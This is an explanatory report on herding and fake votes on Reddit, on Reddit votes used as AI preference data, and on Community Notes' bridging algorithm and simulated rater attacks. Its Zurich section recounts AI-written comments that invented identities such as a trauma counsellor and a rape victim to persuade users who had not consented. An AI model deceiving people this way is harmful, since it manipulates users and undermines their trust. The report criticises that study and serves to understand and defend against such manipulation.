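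Dizikes (2013), in *Views you can use?*, reports clear herding for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, fun or general news. This isn't enough to conclude that IT readers think for themselves, because the 4,049 comments were spread over seven topics, an average of fewer than 600 each.

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the program recorded the final score. A separate program did the same with new comments on posts that were gaining popularity. The researchers subtracted their own votes before comparing scores.

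| What received the vote | Average effect of a false upvote | Average effect of a false downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | 25% higher | No clear change |
| Posts on Reddit | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit | No significant change | 37% lower |

Outcomes were more unequal than the averages suggest. At least half of the 93,019 posts finished with a score of 2 or less, whatever the program did. A false upvote mostly helped posts that were going to do well anyway. It made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, and it worked about as well after an hour as it did immediately. For comments, the effect of a vote mostly faded with the delay.

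The sites probably differ on downvotes because of how they order comments. According to *Meta*, a forum post about the earlier experiment, the unnamed site didn't sort comments by popularity, so readers still saw a downvoted comment and could correct the vote. On Reddit, one downvote can push a new comment down the page or out of the top 200, so fewer readers see it and can correct the vote. Glenski and Weninger didn't record where each comment stood on the page, so they couldn't test this explanation.

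The treatment groups in the Reddit comment experiment also differ too much in size. The program should have chosen each treatment equally often, but the sample contains 35,704 comments with a false upvote, 31,830 with a false downvote and 28,952 with neither. Chance would almost never produce differences this large. Either the program assigned votes wrongly or some comments dropped out of the sample, and if the missing comments were unusual, the 37% figure is biased. The three groups of posts are almost the same size, which makes the post results more trustworthy.

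### How often the best post wins

How much early luck matters depends partly on whether good posts eventually rise to the top. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) reports that the researcher Eric Gilbert found Reddit overlooked 52% of its most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Better titles may not explain why later attempts succeeded, since Nieman Lab quotes Gilbert as saying that most resubmissions kept most of the original title's words. His figure leaves out good links that failed once and were never resubmitted, so it doesn't measure how many Reddit missed for good.

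*Characterizing behavioral trends in a community driven discussion platform* (2019) cites an earlier finding that users rated 73% of posts before viewing the content.

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to compare Reddit's scores with independent opinions. Players saw two images from the same subreddit, with titles but no scores. They chose the one they preferred and guessed which had done better on Reddit. The game collected 20,674 preferences on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

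Most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. When one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, the figure was almost 90%, though the game included few such pairs. Reddit scores therefore separate hits from failures fairly well, but are poor for ranking two successful posts.

Some of the mismatches are sampling error. If 55% of all people prefer an image, a group of 50 will favour the other about a fifth of the time. Many players also came from a subreddit about games, and their tastes may have differed from those of the original voters.

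A player's own preference matched the Reddit winner only 54% of the time, while their guess about the winner was right 61% of the time. This suggests that people match a crowd's choice slightly more often when they predict it than when they give their own preference. If an AI developer paid annotators for matching the majority, the annotators could guess the majority's choice instead of giving their own judgment.

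Glenski and colleagues suggest hiding small differences in score, since they mean little, and partly randomising the order of posts. A random order spreads attention more evenly, but it also shows readers more bad posts.

### Fake votes

People have exploited Reddit's sensitivity to early votes with fake accounts and bought votes. Researchers at Thinkst, a security consultancy, created fake accounts and easily pushed posts to the top of r/netsec, a subreddit about computer security. In the much larger r/worldnews, they had less success promoting posts but could still bury them, in one case cutting a score from 70 to 30. Moderators of r/netsec spotted only 20 of the 50 fake accounts, according to Vice.

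Buying votes was also cheap. SiliconANGLE (2016) describes a test that got two made-up stories onto Reddit's front page for less than $200. The Next Web (2017) reports that a public relations firm bought upvotes on the freelance marketplace Fiverr to push an article to the top of r/politics, and that over 50 media outlets covered the story within days. These cases have no comparison group, and people are more likely to publicise the campaigns that worked. But if one random vote raises a post's average score by 11%, a few dozen well-timed votes could plausibly raise it by much more.

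Reddit has long blurred the vote totals it displays so that people running bots can't easily tell whether their votes count. It also revokes inauthentic votes, and in June 2026 it said it was revoking nearly 2 million a day, according to PPC Land. Global Dating Insights adds that this was the rate over three months and that Reddit uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour. The figure is a poor measure of how clean the scores are without the number of fake votes that Reddit missed. It could rise because detection improved or because cheating increased.

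Removing a fake vote also doesn't undo its influence on other people. In the Reddit experiment, posts with a false upvote still finished 11% higher after the researchers subtracted that vote, because real users had added their own. A platform has to catch a fake vote before many people see its effects.

### The Zurich experiment

Bots can also write the content that people vote on. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Willison (2025) says in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the team used dozens of accounts and checked the comments before posting them.

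Users of r/changemyview can mark comments that changed their minds. iAfrica reports that, by this measure, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones in a draft of the findings. The researchers also wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

The persuasion figure is open to some doubt. The human comments came from ordinary users, who may not have been trying as hard to persuade. Some of the AI's success may also have come from lying about personal experience. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists invented identities including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

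The main ethical objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. The instructions to the AI falsely stated that users had given informed consent. The subreddit's rules banned AI-written comments, and the moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also called it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* and said the researchers had failed the people they may have manipulated.

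The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. Ho (2025) reports that a university spokeswoman told the Washington Post an ethics committee had reviewed the project. A Swiss news headline in the University of Lucerne's *Nau.ch* (2025) says the researchers withdrew the study.

The experiment suggests that checks for fake voters can miss a problem with using Reddit votes as data. The people who marked the AI comments as persuasive could all have been real, with one account each. Their votes would then pass any test for bots, even though they were responding to invented life stories.

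### Paying users for upvotes

In May 2020, Reddit launched Community Points, a short-lived attempt to turn karma into tokens that some subreddits could issue on a blockchain. Forkast explains that r/CryptoCurrency users earned "Moons" each month based on the upvotes they received and other activity, such as taking part in polls. According to Platformer's *Why Reddit is still betting on the blockchain*, the proposed uses included polls that gave active members more weight.

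Basing voting power on contributions is different from basing it on token purchases, but the difference can disappear. Users could transfer their points, so a poll that counted all the points in a user's account would have let people buy votes. Tokens with a market price also give people a financial reason to collect upvotes.

Reddit ended the programme in November 2023, saying that it saw no way to expand it across the site and that regulation had made expansion harder (The Verge, 2023). A Reddit executive implied that the closure affected only three or four subreddits (Fortune, 2024). With so few communities and no controlled comparison, the experiment can't show whether weighted polls led to better decisions.

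Symbolic rewards may not change behaviour much either. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from accounts that looked human or were openly bots. The accounts told some users that the award was for their logic, sensitivity or integrity, and told others that they had won it in a lottery. The awards didn't make users more active, and lottery awards from bots could make them less active.

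### Turning upvotes into preference data

Reddit's votes appeal to AI developers because they are plentiful and free to collect. Stanford NLP's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, each labelled to show which comment Reddit users preferred. It is meant to train reward models to recognise helpful answers. Stanford NLP notes that Anthropic has also collected preferences from Reddit, by another method, but has not published them.

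Comparing scores directly would favour early comments, because more people have had time to see them. SHP therefore keeps a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose a question has three answers:

| Answer | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 40 |
| B | 10:00 | 15 |
| C | 11:00 | 60 |

C beats both A and B despite having had less time, so the dataset records that people preferred C to A and C to B. It leaves out A and B as a pair, because A's lead might come from its head start. (One line of the dataset's documentation states this rule backwards, but the rest makes the intention clear.)

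Stanford NLP also requires the post to have a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2, which means one more upvote than downvotes. It leaves out edited posts and comments by moderators or by the person who asked the question, and collects at most 50 comments per post.

The timing rule creates a bias of its own. The first answer to a question can never be the preferred one, and early answers in general appear mainly as the less preferred answer in a pair. If A had a score of 500, its pair with C would disappear too, and the most popular answer wouldn't be in the dataset at all. Later writers can also read the earlier answers and improve on them, so a reward model may learn to favour answers that sound like replies to a discussion.

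The rule doesn't remove herding among voters, either. If B gets a lucky upvote in its first minute, or someone downvotes A out of spite, B may end up higher on the page and so collect more votes. The pair still passes the rule's test because B was posted later. Stanford NLP acknowledges that people who voted independently might have produced different labels.

Small differences in votes can greatly change the data. Suppose 20 earlier comments and one later comment all have a score of 2. Their scores are tied, so no pair involving the later comment qualifies. One more upvote for the later comment creates 20 recorded preferences, and in training each counts as much as a pair with scores of 900 and 300. A voter in a quiet thread can therefore have far more influence than one in a busy thread, even though Reddit counts their votes equally.

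Stanford NLP suggests using only pairs in which one score is at least double the other, with no more than five pairs per post. On cooking questions, a model trained this way was more accurate on most test pairs despite having less data. This filtering reduces the influence of stray votes, but a lead of 60 to 20 could still have begun with a stray vote.

A developer also cannot reweight the voters. Reddit publishes scores but not who voted for what, so nobody outside the company can calculate the effective number of raters, give prolific voters less weight or look for accounts that vote together. The developer can change only how much each pair, post or subreddit counts. These weights are currently quite uneven. Two subreddits about cooking and baking supply a quarter of all the pairs, while questions for doctors supply about 2%.

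### What a reward model learns from the votes

SteamSHP-XL, a model that Stanford NLP trained on SHP and on Anthropic's helpfulness data, picks the preferred comment 72.8% of the time. That figure measures how well it predicts Reddit's votes, which isn't quite the same as how well it recognises a helpful answer. If voters favour confident writing, a model that learns to favour it too will score higher.

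Random errors in the labels do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose 90% of people would independently prefer answer X to Y, but random errors reverse 20% of the labels. The share of labels favouring X falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. In the Bradley-Terry model, X's lead in reward shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but X still ranks first. With enough data, random errors mostly make the reward model less confident. A consistent bias towards a certain style or kind of voter can put the wrong answer first, and more data from the same source won't correct it.

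Some of these biases are known. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and come mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. The preferred comment may not be the more accurate one, since most comments cite no sources. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, cites earlier evidence that upvotes depend partly on how people write. It also links a comment's visibility, formality and personal voice to whether the tool selects it.

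Researchers still use SHP to evaluate newer methods. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes comment pairs from four of SHP's subreddits and scores the results with a smaller SteamSHP model. Because that model was also trained on SHP, reproducing a bias in Reddit's votes could count as an improvement. A better check would be to have people judge a sample of the pairs without seeing the scores, as GuessTheKarma players did with images.

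AI-written comments are a newer concern. SHP contains 41,646 pairs from r/changemyview, but its posts date from before 2023, so they don't include the Zurich comments. Anyone who collects a new dataset from Reddit will have to deal with those and other AI-written comments.

### Should annotators see one another's ratings?

A developer who assigns pairs to annotators already avoids one cause of herding, because earlier votes don't affect which answers people see. But if annotators could see earlier ratings, the change of opinion that Muchnik and colleagues found would remain. Judging an AI's answer also takes more work than voting on a comment, which could make annotators more tempted to copy those ratings. The size of the effect might differ for trained annotators, so the 32% measured on a news site shouldn't be used as a forecast for them.

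Suppose five annotators are each right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the first judges independently and the other four copy that answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Yet the annotators now always agree, whereas two independent annotators would agree 58% of the time. A developer who treated agreement as a sign of quality would think the copying had improved the data, and one who gave more weight to annotators who agree with others would favor the copiers.

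Hiding the ratings until everyone has answered is an easy way to prevent this. It's also worth randomising which answer comes first, as GuessTheKarma did with its images. Feedback given afterwards can still teach annotators what the majority likes and influence their later answers, so it's safer to train them on questions with a known answer.

Annotators can still learn from each other, for example when one of them notices that some code doesn't run. The developer can record each annotator's first choice, then show them the others' reasons and let them revise it. By comparing the first and final choices on questions with known answers, the developer can check whether discussion moves annotators towards the correct answer or only towards the majority.

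## How Community Notes finds agreement between opposed raters

Reddit's equal votes prevent plutocracy, but the larger side in a dispute can still win every time. Twitter faced this problem with Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes that it launched in January 2021. At first, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters rated it helpful. A large or well-organised group could reach that share without any support from its opponents. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard et al., 2022) describes the bridging algorithm that replaced this rule, and X still uses the same basic model.

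### The rating model

Raters mark each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts each rating by adding four terms:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

| Term | Name | What it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Global average | The general tendency to call notes helpful |
| iᵤ | Rater leniency | One rater's habit of being more or less generous than others |
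| iₙ | Note intercept | Support for the note that the other terms don't explain |
| fᵤ × fₙ | Rater viewpoint times note viewpoint | Support from the note's own side and opposition from the other side |

Suppose the global average is 0.4, a rater's leniency is 0.1, and a note has an intercept of 0.2 and a viewpoint of −0.6. If the rater's viewpoint is −0.5, the product of the two viewpoints is +0.3 and the predicted rating is 1.0. For an equally lenient rater with a viewpoint of +0.5, the product is −0.3 and the predicted rating is 0.4.

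The algorithm starts with small random viewpoints, without labels for who is on the left or the right, and adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the recorded ratings as well as possible. People who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. The plus and minus signs are arbitrary, since reversing all of them leaves every prediction unchanged.

In the United States, the resulting scale is clearly political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a viewpoint on one side of zero, while 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a viewpoint on the other.

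This technique, called matrix factorization, is better known for recommending films. Film sites use the viewpoint product to predict what each person will like, whereas Community Notes uses it only to account for partisan support and judges each note by its intercept.

The method needs many overlapping ratings. Wojcik and colleagues left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had made fewer than ten. Most AI preference data has only one judgment per pair, so it would fall short of the five-rating minimum.

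### Two notes with the same average

Suppose six raters have a viewpoint of −1 and two have a viewpoint of +1. All eight rate two notes, and each note gets six helpful ratings.

| | Helpful, raters at −1 | Helpful, raters at +1 | Mean rating | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

We fit a straight line to each note's ratings, with the rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The intercept is the line's height at viewpoint 0. For note A, the line falls from 1 at −1 to 0 at +1, so the intercept is 0.50. For note B, it rises from 0.67 to 1 over the same range, so the intercept is 0.83. A majority vote can't separate the two notes, but note B has the higher intercept because it has support from both sides.

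The example leaves out leniency and the penalties described below, and it treats the raters' viewpoints as known. Its intercepts also include the global average, so they can't be compared with the algorithm's threshold of 0.40.

With only two viewpoints, equally far from zero, the intercept is the average of the two camps' averages, so each camp counts for half, however many raters it has. Each of the six raters in the larger camp has a weight of 1/12 and each of the two in the smaller camp has 1/4, so the effective number of raters is 6 instead of 8. Bridging therefore weights raters, but the weights change from note to note. If six raters at +1 and two at −1 rated the next note, those at −1 would have the larger weights.

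### Why the penalties matter

The algorithm doesn't simply look for the closest fit. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large numbers:

Σ(rating − prediction)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σiᵤ² + Σiₙ²) + 0.03 × (Σfᵤ² + Σfₙ²)

The penalty on the averages and intercepts is five times the penalty on the viewpoints. This matters most when all of a note's raters come from one camp, since their support could mean that the note is good or that it suits their side. Suppose six raters with a viewpoint of −1 all rate a note 0.5 higher than the global average and their leniency predict. With the raters' viewpoints held fixed, the explanation with the lowest penalty attributes five-sixths of this support to viewpoint and one-sixth to the note, which gives the note an intercept of about 0.08.

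If two raters at +1 also rate the note 0.5 higher than expected, the intercept rises to about 0.49, a much larger increase than another hundred raters from the first camp would produce. A note viewpoint that explains the first camp's support would predict opposition from the second, so the algorithm has to attribute nearly all the support to the intercept.

X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept at or below −0.08 is labeled "not helpful", and one in between is labeled "needs more ratings". Wojcik and colleagues chose strict settings because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than hiding a good one.

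The penalty makes it very hard for a note to pass with ratings from only one side, though the basic model doesn't set a quota for each. X has since added more explicit checks. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists a minimum level of net helpful ratings and a rule that the note's viewpoint score must be within 0.5 of zero. According to *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the algorithm, X also refits the model with invented extreme ratings to see how far a note's score could fall. If enough raters give the same specific complaint about a note, the threshold rises to 0.5.

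### How raters earn influence

To join Community Notes, people need an X account that is at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) explains that new contributors can only rate notes. Their rating score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. They can write notes once the score reaches 5.

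Raters can also lose their influence over which notes appear. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the algorithm runs once to give each note a provisional status, then calculates how often each rater's early ratings matched that status. It runs again without the raters who matched less than 66% of the time. To be included in the second run, raters who also write notes must have at least five provisionally helpful notes for every unhelpful one. In the pilot data, these filters removed about half of both the raters and the ratings.

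The designers tried to stop people from passing the filter by copying other raters. At first, a rating counted towards a rater's record only if it was among the note's first five and came within 48 hours of the note's creation. Later, any rating counted if it came before the note's first verdict. X publishes the ratings after a 48-hour delay, so raters can't easily look up the likely verdict.

*Community Notes by X* criticises the filter for asking raters to give their honest opinion and also to predict the group's verdict, which it considers contradictory. UMA's slashing creates a similar conflict. The incentive to match the group is weaker in Community Notes because raters don't lose money, and because notes that "need more ratings" don't affect a rater's record, so raters can support their own side's notes in an unresolved dispute without losing influence. But a rater who honestly disagrees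 with more than a third of the settled verdicts does lose influence, even if they are right.

Very active raters have less direct power than the prolific annotators in Anthropic's early data, because each person can rate a note only once. However, active raters take part in more decisions, and their ratings do more to determine what the viewpoint scale measures. Andreou and Sirivianos put the Gini coefficient of ratings per rater at 0.718, where 0 means everyone rates equally often and values near 1 mean a few people do almost all the rating. They warn that these heavy raters may not represent the wider community, but they didn't test whether removing them would change which notes appear.

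Note writing is also concentrated among a small share of contributors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 1% of those allowed to write notes had written 31.2% of the notes. One account, which appears to be automated, wrote 33,186 notes, mostly about cryptocurrency scams and impersonation.

### How many notes appear, and how fast

Most notes are not shown to the public. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings up to January 2025. X was showing 7.9% of the notes, while 88.1% needed more ratings and 4.0% had been rejected. Raters called notes helpful in 59.7% of their ratings, so general hostility to notes doesn't explain the low share shown.

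Later figures are higher, partly because researchers counted different notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report 12.0% up to March 2025, but only for notes that called a post misleading. This excludes notes arguing that a post needs no correction, which X doesn't intend to display. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes up to June 2026 and found that X had published 10.85% of the notes. They left out notes with fewer than five ratings, which can't be published. These figures therefore don't show that the share of notes published has risen since January 2025.

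Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tracked the share over time in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. It peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% in May 2025. Writers were also leaving sooner. In early 2023, 63% were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% in late 2024.

The low success rate may contribute to this. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) compares writers whose notes fell just above and just below the publication threshold, and finds that having a note published leads people to write more later. Notes this close to the threshold should be similar in quality, so this is better evidence of causation than a comparison of all successful and unsuccessful writers.

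Some languages have too few raters. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of the Greek notes. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that this share would rise to 11.7% if Greek notes had the same spread of rating counts as notes in general. Recruiting more Greek raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

Notes also tend to arrive late. Between January and March 2025, half of the notes that X showed had appeared within 4 hours and 47 minutes of being written, but the median delay from the original post was over 15 hours. The mean over the first four years was 26 hours, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. A note can't appear until someone has seen the post and written a correction, and raters from both sides have rated it.

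In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the design team, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues argue that such figures make the system look slower than it is. A note about a reused photo or video can appear automatically on every matching post, often within minutes, and studies that count each note once miss these copies. They also point out that professional fact-checks often take days.

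### Effects on readers

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users who weren't contributors. They showed people potentially misleading tweets, added notes for a random subset, and asked whether they agreed with each tweet's main claim. In the first large test, in December 2021, notes chosen by matrix factorization made people 41% less likely to agree. Notes chosen by the old 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%, the same as the average for all the notes tested.

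A second test, in April 2022, used only the new algorithm and found a 26% reduction. The first figure may have been partly luck, because the researchers had tried several algorithms on just 38 notes and kept the best. The second test also included notes that scored too low for public display, which could have weakened the effect. The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

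The result depends on the question asked. The notes had no substantial effect on whether people called the tweet itself accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth.

Bridging had a clearer advantage when people rated how helpful the notes were. Republicans rated the notes chosen by the algorithm about 10 percentage points higher than those chosen by the other methods, and Democrats rated them about 3 points higher. Other research in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found that people trust notes with explanations more than simple misinformation labels. The explanations may account for some of that trust, so not all of it is evidence for the scoring method.

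Notes also affect what people share. In a randomised test on Twitter, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it. Baxter and colleagues cite later studies in which notes reduced resharing by 50–61% and made authors about 80% more likely to delete their posts.

Timing limits how much sharing a note can prevent. One study in the review found that a typical post had reached 80% of its audience by the time a note appeared. If the note then halves further sharing, and sharing is proportional to audience, it prevents only about 10% of all the sharing that would have happened. Another study found that replies became 13.2% angrier after a note appeared.

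The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but mostly covers notes that people could agree on. Baxter and colleagues cite a study in a medical journal that found notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be highly accurate. Other researchers have found that contributors' judgments often match those of professional fact-checkers.

### Adoption and recent changes

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. Meta's official guide, *Community Notes*, describes the same bridging rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A contributor's ratings count only after they have submitted ten, and a published note's status locks after two weeks.

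Meta has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. By September 2026, it was starting to test notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it plans to keep professional fact-checkers until it is confident that notes work well. Truong and colleagues report that Meta had published only about 6% of its notes by mid-2025. Neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers access to its rating data, so nearly all independent evidence on bridging comes from X.

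AI accounts began submitting notes on X in late 2025, while people still rated them, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, which people and AI write together (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

Outsiders can also check less than before. X keeps only its latest data release online. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, after the same filtering, the July 2026 release contained 55.7 million ratings, about a quarter of what they had used from June. The code is still public, but nobody can fully audit old decisions without the ratings behind them.

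### When correct notes stay hidden

Community Notes measures agreement, but people can agree on something false. Critics mainly worry about disagreement over correct notes, because a political group can keep such a note from appearing by rejecting it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same periods.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
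|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

In contrast, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation appeared. Few people have a political reason to defend a scam.

These figures don't show how many correct notes stayed hidden, because election notes might also be worse on average. A dispute in June 2026 is clearer evidence. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The claim came from a screenshot of an Associated Press feed that had updated some candidates' totals a minute before Pratt's. He had gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals.

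In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made this claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked it, citing sources such as the county's results, but none of the 60 appeared. Most had plenty of ratings, so a shortage of raters wasn't the main problem. The case shows that the algorithm can hide a correction even when anyone can check the facts, but it can't show how often this happens, because DiResta chose it as an example of the system failing.

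The designers reply that a note is useful only if it informs people. Coleman questions the point of showing a correct note that won't inform anyone, and argues that notes that seem biased could reduce trust in the whole system. Baxter says a note that opposed raters can't agree on may be unable to change minds, but a better-written one might. He adds that people who disagree about a war can still agree that a video of a bombing is two years old.

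Their own survey gives only partial support for this. Notes chosen by the 84% rule had about half the effect of those chosen by bridging, but they still made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet. So a note can inform readers even if the bridging algorithm doesn't choose it. However, all the notes in that test had scored well under at least one of eight algorithms, so they may have been less divisive than the notes about Pratt. The survey also didn't measure whether seeing a note that seems biased makes people trust later notes less.

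Raters also aren't typical readers. They choose which notes to rate, and *Community Notes by X* describes a study of the pilot which suggests that they are more partisan than the average user. A note that divides them might still persuade many people who come across the post. Showing no note can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite experiments in which warnings on some false headlines made other false headlines, without warnings, seem more accurate.

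X could test the designers' argument by showing accurate but deadlocked notes to a random group of readers. Researchers could then measure what those readers believe about the claims the notes address and, some weeks later, how much they trust other notes. If trust fell sharply among people on the side that rejected the notes, the case for hiding such notes would be much stronger.

Even if X keeps the bridging rule, it has to decide which disagreements a note must bridge. The current model places each rater on a single viewpoint scale. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it with two scales and tested both versions on held-out ratings. Adding the second scale reduced the prediction error by 6.0%, while adding a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. They interpret the first scale as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The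 second interpretation is less certain because it rests mainly on which topics divide raters along that scale.

They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second viewpoint wouldn't by itself get these notes published, because their intercepts are low in both versions, so X would also have to change its publication rule. Requiring agreement on both scales would hide more notes, while accepting agreement on either would show more, including some that people who distrust institutions would reject.

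## Simulated attacks on Community Notes and the repairs proposed

When X hides a correct note, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether raters honestly disagreed or some of them wanted to bury it. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers decide how good each note is and how each rater behaves, then run the scoring algorithm and count its mistakes. Researchers can also add hostile ratings to a copy of X's data without affecting the live site.

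### Mistakes with honest raters

Truong and colleagues simulated raters who fit the algorithm's assumptions. Each note has a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint, and each rater has a leniency and a viewpoint. A note should appear if its true values meet X's thresholds for helpfulness and viewpoint.

In the first test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The algorithm hid only 1.3% of the notes that deserved to appear, and 7.0% of the notes it published didn't deserve to appear. Real ratings are much sparser, so in the main simulations 10,750 raters gave 1.84 million ratings to 20,000 notes, less than 1% of all possible ratings. As on X, some raters gave far more ratings than others, and some notes received far more.

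The algorithm then hid many more good notes than in the first test. It hid over 40% of them in every condition according to the paper's results section, although the discussion section gives 30–40% for the simplest condition. Sparse ratings may not explain the whole increase, because the notes also varied more in helpfulness.

Some conditions made the errors much worse. When raters differed greatly in leniency, over 80% of the helpful notes stayed hidden. When notes were strongly slanted but raters weren't, almost 80% of the published notes didn't deserve to appear. Few notes in that test deserved to appear because most were too slanted, and raters with moderate views gave the algorithm little evidence of the slant.

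In the simplest condition, most of the wrongly published notes probably fell just short of deserving publication, since published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. The helpful notes that stayed hidden are the bigger problem, and data from real posts also suggest this. Truong and colleagues cite a report on election disinformation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The report found that X showed no note on 74% of the misleading posts for which users had written an accurate one.

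### When a minority marks down good notes

Truong and colleagues then made some raters hostile. These raters reversed their usual ratings of helpful notes and rated everything else honestly. When about 12% of raters did this every time, the algorithm hid every helpful note and published only unhelpful ones. When hostile raters did it only about 70% of the time, more than 20% of raters had to be hostile to produce the same result. The hostile raters didn't need to communicate with one another.

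The paper attributes the collapse to the reputation filter, which removes raters who often disagree with the algorithm's provisional verdicts. When hostile raters are rare, good notes still get a "helpful" verdict, so raters who mark them down build up a poor record and the filter removes nearly all of them. At about 12%, hostile raters are numerous enough to change the verdicts. Marking down a good note then no longer counts as a mistake, so the filter stops removing the raters who do it.

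This explains why the filter fails, but probably not why the whole algorithm does. When Truong and colleagues switched the filter off, the error rates were about the same, so the filter can't have given much protection even while it was working. When hostile raters targeted only one side's notes, most of the raters the filter removed were honest.

A rough calculation shows how a minority can sink a popular note. According to Selvam and colleagues, the global average and the average rater's leniency are both about 0.17 on X. For a note with an average number of ratings, from raters whose viewpoints balance out, the intercept is then approximately

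(mean rating − 0.34) / 1.15

where 1.15 reflects the penalty on large intercepts. A note that everyone calls helpful gets about 0.57. To reach the threshold of 0.40, a note needs a mean rating of 0.80, so hostile raters can keep even a universally liked note from passing if they supply just over 20% of its ratings.

The collapse at 12% may also have happened because the algorithm treated the hostile raters as one side of a genuine dispute, since they disagreed with everyone else about all the best notes. Honest raters weren't polarised in this test, so their split with the hostile raters could have become the main disagreement on the viewpoint scale. A note would then have needed the hostile raters' approval. Truong and colleagues didn't test this, but in a related simulation they found that the algorithm's estimates of viewpoint became much less accurate once there were enough hostile raters.

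In that simulation, the hostile raters marked down only helpful notes from one side, as a political group might. When they made up about 20% of raters, the share of the targeted side's notes that appeared fell from around 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. To hide 90% of the helpful targeted notes, hostile raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised raters were and whose notes they tended to rate.

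The simulations used data from about 1.15 million raters, so an attack by 12% of them would take 138,000 people. A campaign of that size against all helpful notes is unlikely. An attack on a single note, however, depends on the attackers' share of that note's ratings, and four people can supply a fifth of the ratings on a typical note in Greek.

People have tried this on X. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note corrected a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. It had reached "helpful" status in about three hours and lost that status after about a day. Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel. The timing doesn't prove that subscribers caused the note to lose its status,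 because this can also happen when ordinary contributors add ratings.

### Accounts that only seem to disagree

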